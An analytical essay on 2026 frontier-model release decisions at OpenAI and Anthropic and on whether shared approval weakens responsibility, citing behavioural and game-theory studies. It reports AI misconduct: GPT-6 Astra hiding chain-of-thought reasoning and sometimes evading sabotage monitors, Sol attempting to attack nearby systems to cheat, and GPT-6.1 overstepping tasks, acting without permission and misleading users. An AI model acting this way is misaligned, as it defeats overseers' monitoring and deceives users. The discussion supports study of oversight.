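### GPT-6 Astra, from delay to release

On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing and expert assessment, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Because it could not rule out the Critical level, the company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules.

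A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. This suggests OpenAI was extending a courtesy more than asking for permission. But after what had happened to Fable 5, its executives had good reason to keep officials informed, whatever the formal rules were.

Two pauses in training overlapped with this delay and are easy to confuse with it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It also postponed a larger training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. OpenAI made both decisions to build models safely inside the company, and neither determined whether it should release Astra to customers.

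On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In the same announcement, it said the safeguards were sufficient for release. It had published its first warning only 25 days earlier.

The approvers had evidence of both greater danger and better protection. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into a working attack. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

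One finding counted against the release. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors.

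OpenAI answered that these results came mostly from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the release depend more on the tests of good behaviour. If those tests were misleading, the monitors would be a weaker second defence than they had been for Sol.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the section on these tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main report on the model's safety. It expanded the discussion of limitations, adding that a lack of failures in testing does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. It also clarified how the tests related to Astra's training. The approvers may have known all this on 3 September, or they may have read the same less cautious version as the public.

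Other results relied heavily on judgement. OpenAI found it difficult to decide what score should cause concern on three new tests of dangerous biological skills. It set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored below the threshold on all three tests. An executive who reads only that a model was "below the threshold" may not realise how tentative the threshold is.

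OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber capabilities. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, and even then their use is restricted at first.

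In its announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September, OpenAI did not say whether the chief executive made the final decision himself or delegated it, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether any of the group's members disagreed. The published evidence is consistent with the whole group thinking Astra was ready, but also with the group asking for another three months of testing and the chief executive overruling it.

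The length of the delay is just as uncertain, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. By the company's own account, strengthening its research security had caused "great cost and delays". Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a conference in August that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research".

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

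The updated model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people intend. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, the model carried on with tasks beyond what the user had asked, sometimes acting without permission, and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Jain told the newspaper that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making sure it doesn't give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) relays her comments and reports that OpenAI would now concentrate on making future models safer.

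Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. This is the only one of the 2026 cases in which a developer's own staff reportedly raised the concerns. We don't know the researchers' names, or whether they argued against a release that executives wanted. If they did, the delay would be good evidence that people inside OpenAI can stop a launch. But they may have just passed on bad test results that everyone accepted, which would show only that executives listen when the results are clear.

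It is also unclear who decided. The chief executive may have delegated the decision to Jain, or she may have been explaining someone else's.

The comparison with Astra suggests that approvers may be judging each new model against its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra, which did better than its predecessor on most safety tests, despite the weaker monitoring, but held back GPT-6.1, which did worse than its predecessor. Objecting is easier when a new model is plainly less safe than the one already on sale, because nobody has to prove how dangerous it is in absolute terms. If approvers think this way, their standard is only as good as the last model they approved. Two decisions are too few to establish that they do, and OpenAI has not described such a rule.

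OpenAI gave up its planned October launch of GPT-6.1, but reports disagree on whether it delayed the model or cancelled it. The timing also makes its motives hard to judge. The news came out the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a week after OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models because agents had exceeded their instructions. Executives could have been worried about the test results, political pressure, or both.

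### Anthropic's pauses in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable systems. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

In the same essay, he described delaying the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the six weeks as a delay to a release. However, the passage from Amodei that Johnson quotes distinguishes the training delay from the pause on releases, as does Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause on releases had no fixed length and was a response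 to a specific weakness in the classifiers. The training delay was a precaution, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular security incident had caused it.

Amodei publicly answered for both decisions, but he too wrote "we". It is unclear who first judged the classifiers inadequate, whether anyone at Anthropic wanted to launch anyway, and what role the company's Responsible Scaling Officer played.

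In February, according to Axios, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. It could therefore have gone ahead in November without breaking a promise, and its decision not to shows that a company may hold back without such a commitment. But Anthropic can also resume when it likes, since only Anthropic judges whether its safety work is good enough.

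Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the training delay, because no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. However, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the critic accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date.

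The post also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei spoke of delaying only some models, so those launches don't contradict him, but they make it harder to tell how much business Anthropic gave up. He had made a similar claim in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead over its rivals by holding Mythos back from February to June.

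Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A major index provider was adding the company to its indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy.

### What the cases can show

| | Claude Fable 5 (June) | GPT-6 Astra (August to September) | GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Anthropic's later models (November) |
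|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to approve | Anthropic and, in practice, the US government | The chief executive or a designated person, after advice | The chief executive or a designated person, after advice | Unclear |
| Main evidence | A safeguard failure that Amazon researchers found (Anthropic's account) | Tests by the company and outside specialists | Company tests | The company's view of its own classifiers |
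| Who objected | The Commerce Department, after the launch | Unknown | Unnamed researchers (press account) | Unknown |
| Who decided | The commerce secretary, on the suspension | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who explained it publicly | Anthropic and the commerce secretary | OpenAI, with no individual named | Saachi Jain | Dario Amodei |
| Known cost | 18 days without access | A delay of unknown length | A missed October launch | Delayed launches (company's account) |

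These cases give good reason to think that people at these companies can refuse to approve a release, at least when the evidence is clear and public concern is high. Bad test results preceded a cancelled or postponed launch at OpenAI, and the possibility of a Critical rating led the company to tighten its safeguards and restrict who could use Astra.

We can't learn much from these cases about whether sharing a decision makes approvers careless, because we don't know how closely each person read the evidence or whether they would have read it more closely if they had been deciding alone. We also can't tell whether naming someone as responsible changes the outcome. Jain and Amodei spoke publicly about decisions to hold models back, but they did so afterward, and nobody knows whether they had expected to answer for those decisions personally.

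These cases are also a biased sample. The stories from April 2025 were mostly about haste and came from journalists and former employees who were worried about it. Most of those from late 2026 are about restraint and came largely from companies that were calling for regulation, facing investigations or selling shares. Both sets of stories may still be true, but the change from haste to caution may reflect who was talking as much as how approvers behaved. Companies also released many other models without public dispute. Some of those approvals may have been careless, but nobody had a reason to report them if no harm followed.

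## Do people act less responsibly when they decide together?

Outsiders can't watch the approvers at OpenAI or Anthropic read a safety report, but psychologists and economists have watched volunteers make smaller decisions, alone and in groups. In several well-known experiments, people behaved worse when others were involved, for reasons that depended on the set-up. In one experiment people believed they couldn't change the result, while in another they could pass the blame to someone else. A release process may give approvers one of these reasons but not the other.

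### Witnesses to an emergency

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the press reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing to help. Researchers have since questioned that account, but it led Darley and Latané to test whether people are less likely to act when they know that others could (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968).

Each student sat alone in a room, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom, but the other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing.

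Before the voice cut out, 85% of the students who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other witness and 31% of those who believed there were four. The groups had only 13, 26 and 13 students. Those who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do.

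The students who knew about other witnesses said afterwards that the other witnesses had made no difference to them. If approvers are equally poor judges of their own behaviour, a company will learn little by asking them whether they felt fully responsible.

The victim needed only one person to act. If each of *n* witnesses acts independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With the percentages above, this gives 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five. The extra witnesses almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance, but help would have come later. After 45 seconds, a lone witness would have acted about half the time, while nobody in a group of five would have.

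*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the research and reported that many studies had found people less likely to help when others were present. The effect may depend on how serious the danger looks. *The Psychologist* described an experiment, led by Peter Fischer, in which participants saw a man become violent and could go to help a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had another person with them. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Approvers seldom see danger that plainly, and a model's borderline score on a biology test is easier to leave to somebody else.

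*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of them. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, about four of whom intervened, and each additional bystander raised the odds of somebody helping by roughly 10%. The researchers counted everyone except the two main antagonists as a bystander, so some of the helpers may have been the antagonists' friends. The result is compatible with Darley and Latané's, because the chance that somebody helps can rise with the size of the crowd even if each person in it becomes less likely to help.

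This is reassuring about a release process only if one person acting alone can stop the release. A passer-by can pull two fighters apart without anyone's permission, but OpenAI's safety advisers can only recommend against a launch.

### When one refusal changes nothing

A person is pivotal if their choice alone would change the group's decision. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people do more harm when they are unlikely to be pivotal. They offered students in Bonn €10 to agree to the killing of a healthy mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but the students learned this only afterwards.

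Some students decided alone whether to have one mouse killed. Others decided in groups of eight whether to have eight mice killed, without knowing what the rest of their group had chosen. Each student who agreed got €10, and in the groups, one student's agreement was enough to kill all eight mice. The share who agreed was 46.0% among students deciding alone and 58.6% among those in groups. Every group had at least one student who agreed, so all the mice in the group condition died.

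Falk and colleagues repeated the test with a choice between taking €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, the charity received €120 if all eight members gave up their money and nothing if even one took it. They also ran a version in which members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices.

| What people decided about | How they decided | People | Took the money | Took it in a second round |
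|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Alone | 124 | 46.0% | Not run |
| Mice | In eights, at the same time | 128 | 58.6% | Not run |
| Charity | Alone | 121 | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Charity | In eights, at the same time | 120 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Charity | In eights, in turn | 240 | 72.1% | 86.3% |

A short calculation shows why groups might behave this way. A student who refuses gives up €10, and her refusal saves the mice only if all seven others refuse too. Let *p* be the chance that they do, and let *c* be how much the death of the mice would trouble her, in euros. Refusing spares her an expected *pc*, so agreeing is at least as good for her whenever *pc* ≤ 10. If she decides alone, *p* is 1, and she agrees only if the deaths trouble her by €10 or less. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse, she agrees unless the deaths trouble her by more than €100.

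Consistent with this reasoning, students who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to agree. Falk and colleagues used the students' answers in a model to estimate that only 8.9% would have agreed if each had decided alone about all eight mice, a choice nobody actually faced. But among those certain that refusing was pointless, 17.9% refused anyway.

Most students also overestimated their influence. Given the choices in the first round of the charity experiment, the chance that seven random group members would all give up the money was about 0.2%. In the second round, after students had learned that someone had taken the money, more of them took it. Telling approvers how little influence they have could therefore make them less careful, and giving them more influence would be safer.

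Under Falk and colleagues' rule, one person's agreement was enough to cause the harm. If every approver must agree before a release, each of them has a veto instead, and nobody can say that refusing would have been futile. Approvers may then be tempted to put less effort into finding problems and rely on one another to find them.

The mouse experiment is a closer match for an advisory committee whose members expect the chief executive to launch whatever they say. It also resembles competition between companies, where one developer may expect a rival to release a similar model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause training. The belief that someone else will act anyway can be correct, as it was for most of the students, and still lead to a result that few people want. Falk and colleagues estimated that the average student valued preventing the deaths of eight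 mice at about €71, far more than the €10 on offer.

Professionals use this reasoning too. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud. He said that if he had refused to go along with it, "they would have just found another CFO", but added that this didn't excuse him.

### Handing over the decision and the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied what happens when one person can pass a decision to another. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and had them divide 20 points, which were worth money. The first player could split the points equally, five each, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and a second player and one each for the two receivers. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the receivers could give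 up a point to take as many as seven away from the others.

When the first player chose the unfair split himself, the receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, the receivers took an average of 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when the receivers could punish players, compared with only 17% when they could not. Delegating also earned first players the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

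Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad result. In their experiment, the unfair split had about a 39% chance before anyone moved, judging by what players did. The first player raised that to 40% by delegating, and the second player then made it certain by choosing the unfair split. By this measure the second player was about 98% responsible. The receivers gave the first player about a quarter of the punishment, more than the measure implies, perhaps because he could have guaranteed a fair split and chose not to. Even so, the measure predicted punishment better than theories based on dislike of inequality or on returning unkindness.

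Delegating to a die protected first players less than delegating to another person. When they left the decision to a die and it produced the unfair split, receivers took 2.98 points from them. An executive who says an automated test made the decision might likewise be blamed more than one who can point to a colleague.

People may blame a delegate who has no real power. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) found that people punished an intermediary more when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair results than when the first player chose one directly. The compliance director in our fictional company is in a similar position, because she signed a statement about a launch she couldn't delay.

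However, speaking through someone else can backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce an unfair division of money. Where there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced it. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. A chief executive who sends the head of policy to explain a bad release may therefore make things worse for both.

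In a release process, any senior person who can choose who decides, as OpenAI's chief executive can, faces the temptation to shift blame. There are good reasons to delegate, such as the other person's expertise, and Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately excluded these from their experiment. But the rise from 17% to 56% suggests that if executives are threatened with penalties to make them more careful, some may hand the decision to a subordinate instead.

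### Preferring not to know

People can also protect themselves by not finding out what their choice will do. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had one player, the "dictator", choose between two ways of dividing money with another player. In one version, the dictator could see what he would receive but had to click a button, which was free, to see what the other player would get. Some dictators chose not to find out, and fair choices became less common. Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the test double-blind, with controls for other explanations, and confirmed the result.

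This suggests that when people know the consequences, they act fairly partly because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as unfair. Dana, Weber and Kuang also considered cases where it was unclear who had caused an unfair result. A person who would normally be generous might then act more selfishly, because others couldn't be sure he was to blame.

A release process makes deliberate ignorance easy if detailed results are available but an approver doesn't have to read them. The chief executive in our example could have asked for the full report but settled for two pages. If he suspected that the rest contained bad news, he was much like a dictator who chose not to press the button. The incident that the junior engineer logged as minor is different, because nobody told the chief executive there was anything to ask about. To tell deliberate ignorance from poor reporting, an investigator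 would need to know what the approver could have seen and what he had reason to suspect.

### Taking a cue from the others

Approvers may also relax because their colleagues seem satisfied. Darley and Latané's students couldn't observe one another, so imitation can't explain their result. The version of the charity experiment in which people chose in turn comes closer to testing this. The first person in each group took the money 43.3% of the time, about as often as people who decided alone. Among those who chose later, about 95% took it if somebody before them had, compared with about a third if nobody had.

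We can't tell from these figures how much people were copying one another. Once one person had taken the money, the donation was lost. Those who chose later had nothing left to protect, so they could have taken the money even if they disapproved of the first person's choice.

Beliefs may spread more easily than behaviour. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical paper on wilful ignorance, points out that people keep biased beliefs much more easily when all their peers share them. If everyone at a company wants to launch a model, they could agree that a weak test was good enough without anyone consciously ignoring the evidence.

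Approvers are most likely to influence one another when they sign in sequence and can see the earlier signatures, or when the most senior person speaks first. A safety adviser who receives a form with six signatures may assume that six people have checked the evidence, but all six may have made the same assumption and signed without checking it.

### Why groups may still do better

All these experiments gave people a reason to be selfish and little to learn from one another. Members of a release committee can learn more from one another. The people who tested the model know which tests they skipped, the security staff know what its agents did on the network, and the lawyers know what the company has promised. If the junior engineer had described the February incident to all of them, someone might have realised that the network setting wasn't to blame.

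People tend to underestimate how much a group can improve their reasoning. But discussion can reduce the variety of opinions, so that people's errors no longer cancel out. When people estimate a quantity and hear one another's answers, the group's average can become less accurate even as each person's answer improves. A committee's members may therefore learn from their discussion and still reach a worse decision than if they had written down their views separately and combined them.

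Sharing responsibility can be useful even when it doesn't improve the decision. In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) ran two experiments on whether people join groups to protect themselves from the consequences of bad results. They concluded that joining a group relieves each member of some regret and responsibility.

Sparing approvers regret may help them face a hard decision. People who dread regret may put the decision off, pass it to someone else or accept the default, which in a company with a launch date is usually to launch. Parents who have to decide whether to end a baby's life support often want less control over the decision but hesitate to give it up completely. Deciding with others lets them keep some control without carrying the whole burden.

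The protection of a group makes careless approval easier, but it can also make it easier to object. An adviser who opposes a launch alone risks her career if she turns out to be wrong, and perhaps even if she is right. Executives would find it harder to ignore or punish five advisers who opposed it together.

### From students to approvers

Most participants in the experiments on money and blame were students who stood to gain or lose small sums. They were anonymous, had no training for the task and usually made the decision once. In the mouse experiment, the students collected their pay in sealed envelopes so that nobody could tell what they had chosen. At an AI developer, colleagues know who the approvers are and remember what they said, and a disaster could end an approver's career.

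Reputation should make some approvers more careful, but it also gives them more to protect, and Bartling and Fischbacher's players tried to avoid blame when they had something to lose. Companies in financial trouble sometimes bring in an interim executive to make unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher found one firm advertising that this allowed the permanent leader to "take the helm untainted" by resentment of the predecessor. The firm evidently thought experienced managers would pay to avoid blame.

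Experience does not necessarily solve the problem either. When Bartling and Fischbacher had students play ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish delegators more. Selfish choices in the charity groups also rose between rounds. But an afternoon's experiment is very different from years in a profession, where people can also learn whom to trust and develop standards they expect one another to meet.

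The greatest difference may be that the students in Bonn knew exactly what would happen to the mice and stood to gain only €10. An approver may believe that a model is safe, or that its benefits to millions of people outweigh a small risk, and she could be wrong without being selfish. These experiments are therefore better evidence about approvers who already suspect that a release is dangerous than about those who have overlooked the danger.

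## Do more approvers catch more mistakes?

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that a careful reviewer has a 20% chance of missing. If two reviewers work separately and either can stop the release, both will miss the flaw only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With three reviewers the figure falls to 0.8%, and with six to less than one in 10,000. In general, if each reviewer misses a flaw with probability *m*, all *n* miss it with probability *m*<sup>*n*</sup>.

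The simplest argument for asking more people to approve a release is that more reviewers catch more mistakes. This argument relies on three assumptions that a company can't take for granted: the reviewers' own mistakes are unrelated, each reviewer works as hard as she would alone, and they all act on what they find.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

Reviewers who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. In our fictional company, the evaluations team skipped long unsupervised runs. If a danger appears only in such runs, the team's report will not include it, and people who rely on the report will miss it whether there are ten of them or one.

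Suppose each reviewer misses the flaw 20% of the time, and half of those misses have a common cause of this kind. The common cause then has a probability *c* of 0.1, and when it occurs, everyone misses the flaw. When it is absent, each reviewer independently misses the flaw with probability *r*, which must be about 0.11 to give a total of 20%. All *n* reviewers miss it with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*<sup>*n*</sup>. Two reviewers therefore both miss the flaw about 11% of the time, nearly three times the 4% we would get if all their misses were independent. A third reviewer lowers this only to 10.1%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 10%.

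Varying the evidence is therefore more useful than adding readers. If only a quarter of the misses had a common cause, two reviewers would both miss the flaw about 7% of the time, which is better than ten reviewers can do when half the misses are shared. Even a reviewer who misses 40% of flaws, but independently of the first reviewer, reduces the share that both miss to 8%. An outside evaluator who runs her own tests may therefore add more than another senior executive who reads the company's summary. We don't know how much the mistakes of real approvers overlap, and one half is only an illustration.

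### When each person leaves it to the others

Approvers who notice a problem still have to raise it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), Diekmann analysed a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but each person would rather someone else volunteered. He connected it with the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described.

If several approvers have all seen the same worrying test result, each must decide whether to speak up. Speaking up has a downside of *K*, perhaps an evening's work and some irritated colleagues. If anyone speaks up, every approver gains *U*, because the company avoids a bad release. An approver who speaks up is sure of *U* − *K*, while one who stays silent gets the full *U* unless all the others stay silent too.

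Let *q* be the chance that each of *N* approvers stays silent. Silence is then worth *U*(1 − *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>) on average. When everyone behaves alike, speaking up must be worth the same as silence. If it were worth more, everyone would speak up and any one of them could safely stop, and if it were worth less, nobody would speak up and any one of them would gain by starting. Setting the two values equal gives *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup> = *K*/*U*, so the chance that nobody speaks is *q*<sup>*N*</sup> = (*K*/*U*)<sup>*N*/(*N*−1)</sup>.

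Suppose the burden of speaking up, *K*, is a fifth of the benefit, *U*. A lone approver always speaks up, but everyone stays silent 4% of the time with two approvers, 13% with five, and 17% with ten. Each person's chance of speaking falls from 80% in a group of two to about 33% in a group of five and 16% in a group of ten, and the extra people don't make up for this drop. The approvers don't gain on average by sometimes staying silent, because each can expect *U* − *K*, exactly what she would get by always speaking up.

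The effect may be weaker in real life. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the larger groups were about as likely as a lone witness to produce at least one helper. Speaking up should also harm an approver far less than a catastrophe would. If that harm were 1% of the benefit of preventing the catastrophe, ten approvers would all stay silent only 0.6% of the time. But an approver doesn't know that her objection will prevent a catastrophe. If she suspects that the test result is a fluke, or that the chief executive will launch anyway, she has much less to gain by speaking and is more likely to leave it to someone else. For the same reason, she may leave a 200-page safety report for others to read if six colleagues have also received it.

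Diekmann (1993) points out that the volunteer's dilemma also has stable outcomes in which exactly one person volunteers, although people usually can't reach them without coordination. A company can coordinate its approvers by making one of them responsible for raising a particular kind of danger. She then knows that nobody else will raise it, so she will speak if the benefit to her outweighs the burden. This is a good theoretical reason to have an accountable person, although appointing her doesn't help if she fails to notice the danger.

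### When every approver has a veto

A company might try to solve these problems by requiring every approver to agree before a release. In 1998 the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a similar rule can fail in a jury, because jurors who must be unanimous may vote to convict someone they have reason to think innocent. In this analogy, approving an unsafe model is like convicting an innocent defendant.

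Suppose that half of all models are safe. Each approver privately sees one test result, which is right 80% of the time, and they vote without talking to one another. They think blocking a safe model is as bad as releasing an unsafe one.

One of six approvers sees a bad result. Any one refusal blocks the release, so hers changes the outcome only if the other five approve, and she should decide as if they had. If they approve only when their own results are good, there are five good results against her bad one. Each good result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by four, and her bad one divides them by four. If the odds started even, they are now 256 to 1 in favour of safety, so she approves.

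But her colleagues can reason in the same way. Their approvals are then weaker evidence, because some come from people who saw bad results. In equilibrium, an approver with a bad result is indifferent between approving and refusing. If such a person approves with probability *s*, any given approver will approve an unsafe model with probability *u* = 0.2 + 0.8*s* and a safe one with probability *v* = 0.8 + 0.2*s*. The equilibrium value of *s* satisfies 0.2*v*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.8*u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and an unsafe model then passes with probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>.

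With two approvers, nobody approves against their own evidence, and 4% of unsafe models pass. With three, people whose evidence points against release approve anyway 29% of the time, and 8% of unsafe models pass. With six, they do so 63% of the time, and 12% pass.

| Approvers | All miss the flaw, unrelated mistakes | All miss the flaw, half of mistakes shared | Nobody mentions a flaw they all noticed | Unsafe model passes a unanimous vote |
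|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 10% | 17% | 13% |

Six approvers still release fewer unsafe models than one, but they do worse than two. They also block 37% of safe models, compared with 20% for a single approver. Five people deciding by simple majority would make each kind of mistake about 6% of the time.

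These figures depend heavily on the assumption that blocking a safe model is as bad as releasing an unsafe one, which few people would accept for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. If each approver wanted to be 90% sure that a model was safe, six of them would let through only about 0.5% of unsafe models but would block 61% of safe ones. Requiring unanimity can protect the public well if the approvers fear a disaster much more than a delay. Commercial pressure weakens this protection by making delay seem worse.

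Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors also never talk to each other, unlike the members of a real committee. Coughlan replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) that if jurors can communicate, or if disagreement leads to a mistrial, it can be in their interest to vote honestly. He found that under those conditions unanimity avoids errors better than any other voting rule.

Discussion can make a large difference. If our six approvers shared their results and released a model only when at least four of the six results were good, they would let through 1.7% of unsafe models and block about 10% of safe ones. An approver might also find it easier to refuse if her refusal sent the model back for more tests instead of ending the launch, much as a mistrial allows another trial.

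Whether approvers would share their results honestly is less certain. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen's later research on the incentives to talk led him to think that unanimity encourages discussion less than some people had supposed. In a release committee that must agree unanimously, someone who badly wants to launch could withhold a bad result, because any colleague who heard about it could block the model.

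Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory with volunteers in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They varied the size of the group (three or six), the voting rule and whether people could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of the volunteers voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions differed from what the theory predicted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people with a veto sometimes vote against their own information, but weaker evidence for the exact error rates in the table.

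### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have far more experience with second approvals than AI developers do. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies of this practice. Their quality was very uneven, and three were randomised trials.

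In 2016, observers in a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. For most medicines, the hospital required a second nurse to check the dose independently, without hearing from the first nurse what to expect. Of the 3,563 doses that needed this check, only 36 were checked independently. For another 3,296, the first nurse told the second some of the details, such as the name of the drug, so the second nurse could confirm what she had heard instead of working it out herself.

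The checks made little difference. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses when a second nurse checked and 71 when she did not or left out a step. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers still found no significant benefit, although there could have been a modest one. The checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day.

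However, optional checks seemed to work better. Among 1,577 doses for which the hospital did not require a second check, nurses asked for one 416 times. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. Almost none of these checks were independent either, so independence can't explain the difference. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, and they may have done so when they were unsure about something, which would have given the colleague a real question to answer. The researchers didn't assign the checks at random, so the nurses who asked for help may also have been more careful anyway.

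A small simulation with 43 pairs of nurses gives more direct evidence that a second check can help. Researchers planted errors and told 21 of the pairs to double-check. Seven of those pairs found the errors, compared with two of the other 22. Most pairs in both groups missed them.

Nurses at the Sydney hospital rarely made fully independent checks, even though the hospital had written detailed instructions with a flow chart, so nobody learned whether such checks would have prevented more errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on why nurses skip checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that a check is unnecessary among the causes. It also warns that a recorded check does not prove that the second nurse thought independently.

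### How extra protection can backfire

The nurses' checks mainly wasted time, but extra protection can also make an organisation less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that the extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note by the designer Don Norman, endorses Sagan's three reasons. It begins with common-mode problems, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once. For example, an extra guard might be a thief's accomplice who knows how to get past the others. Sagan's other reasons were that guards may shirk when they have more colleagues, and that managers who feel better protected may overcompensate by taking greater risks. Researchers built a simulation to examine these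 ideas and found that common errors could make the whole system backfire, and that shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a failure by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common error.

Our three calculations leave out the danger of overcompensation. Engineers training a model may skip a test they would otherwise have run if they trust the release committee to catch anything serious. The committee could then receive more dangerous models and leave the company worse off, even if it catches some flaws.

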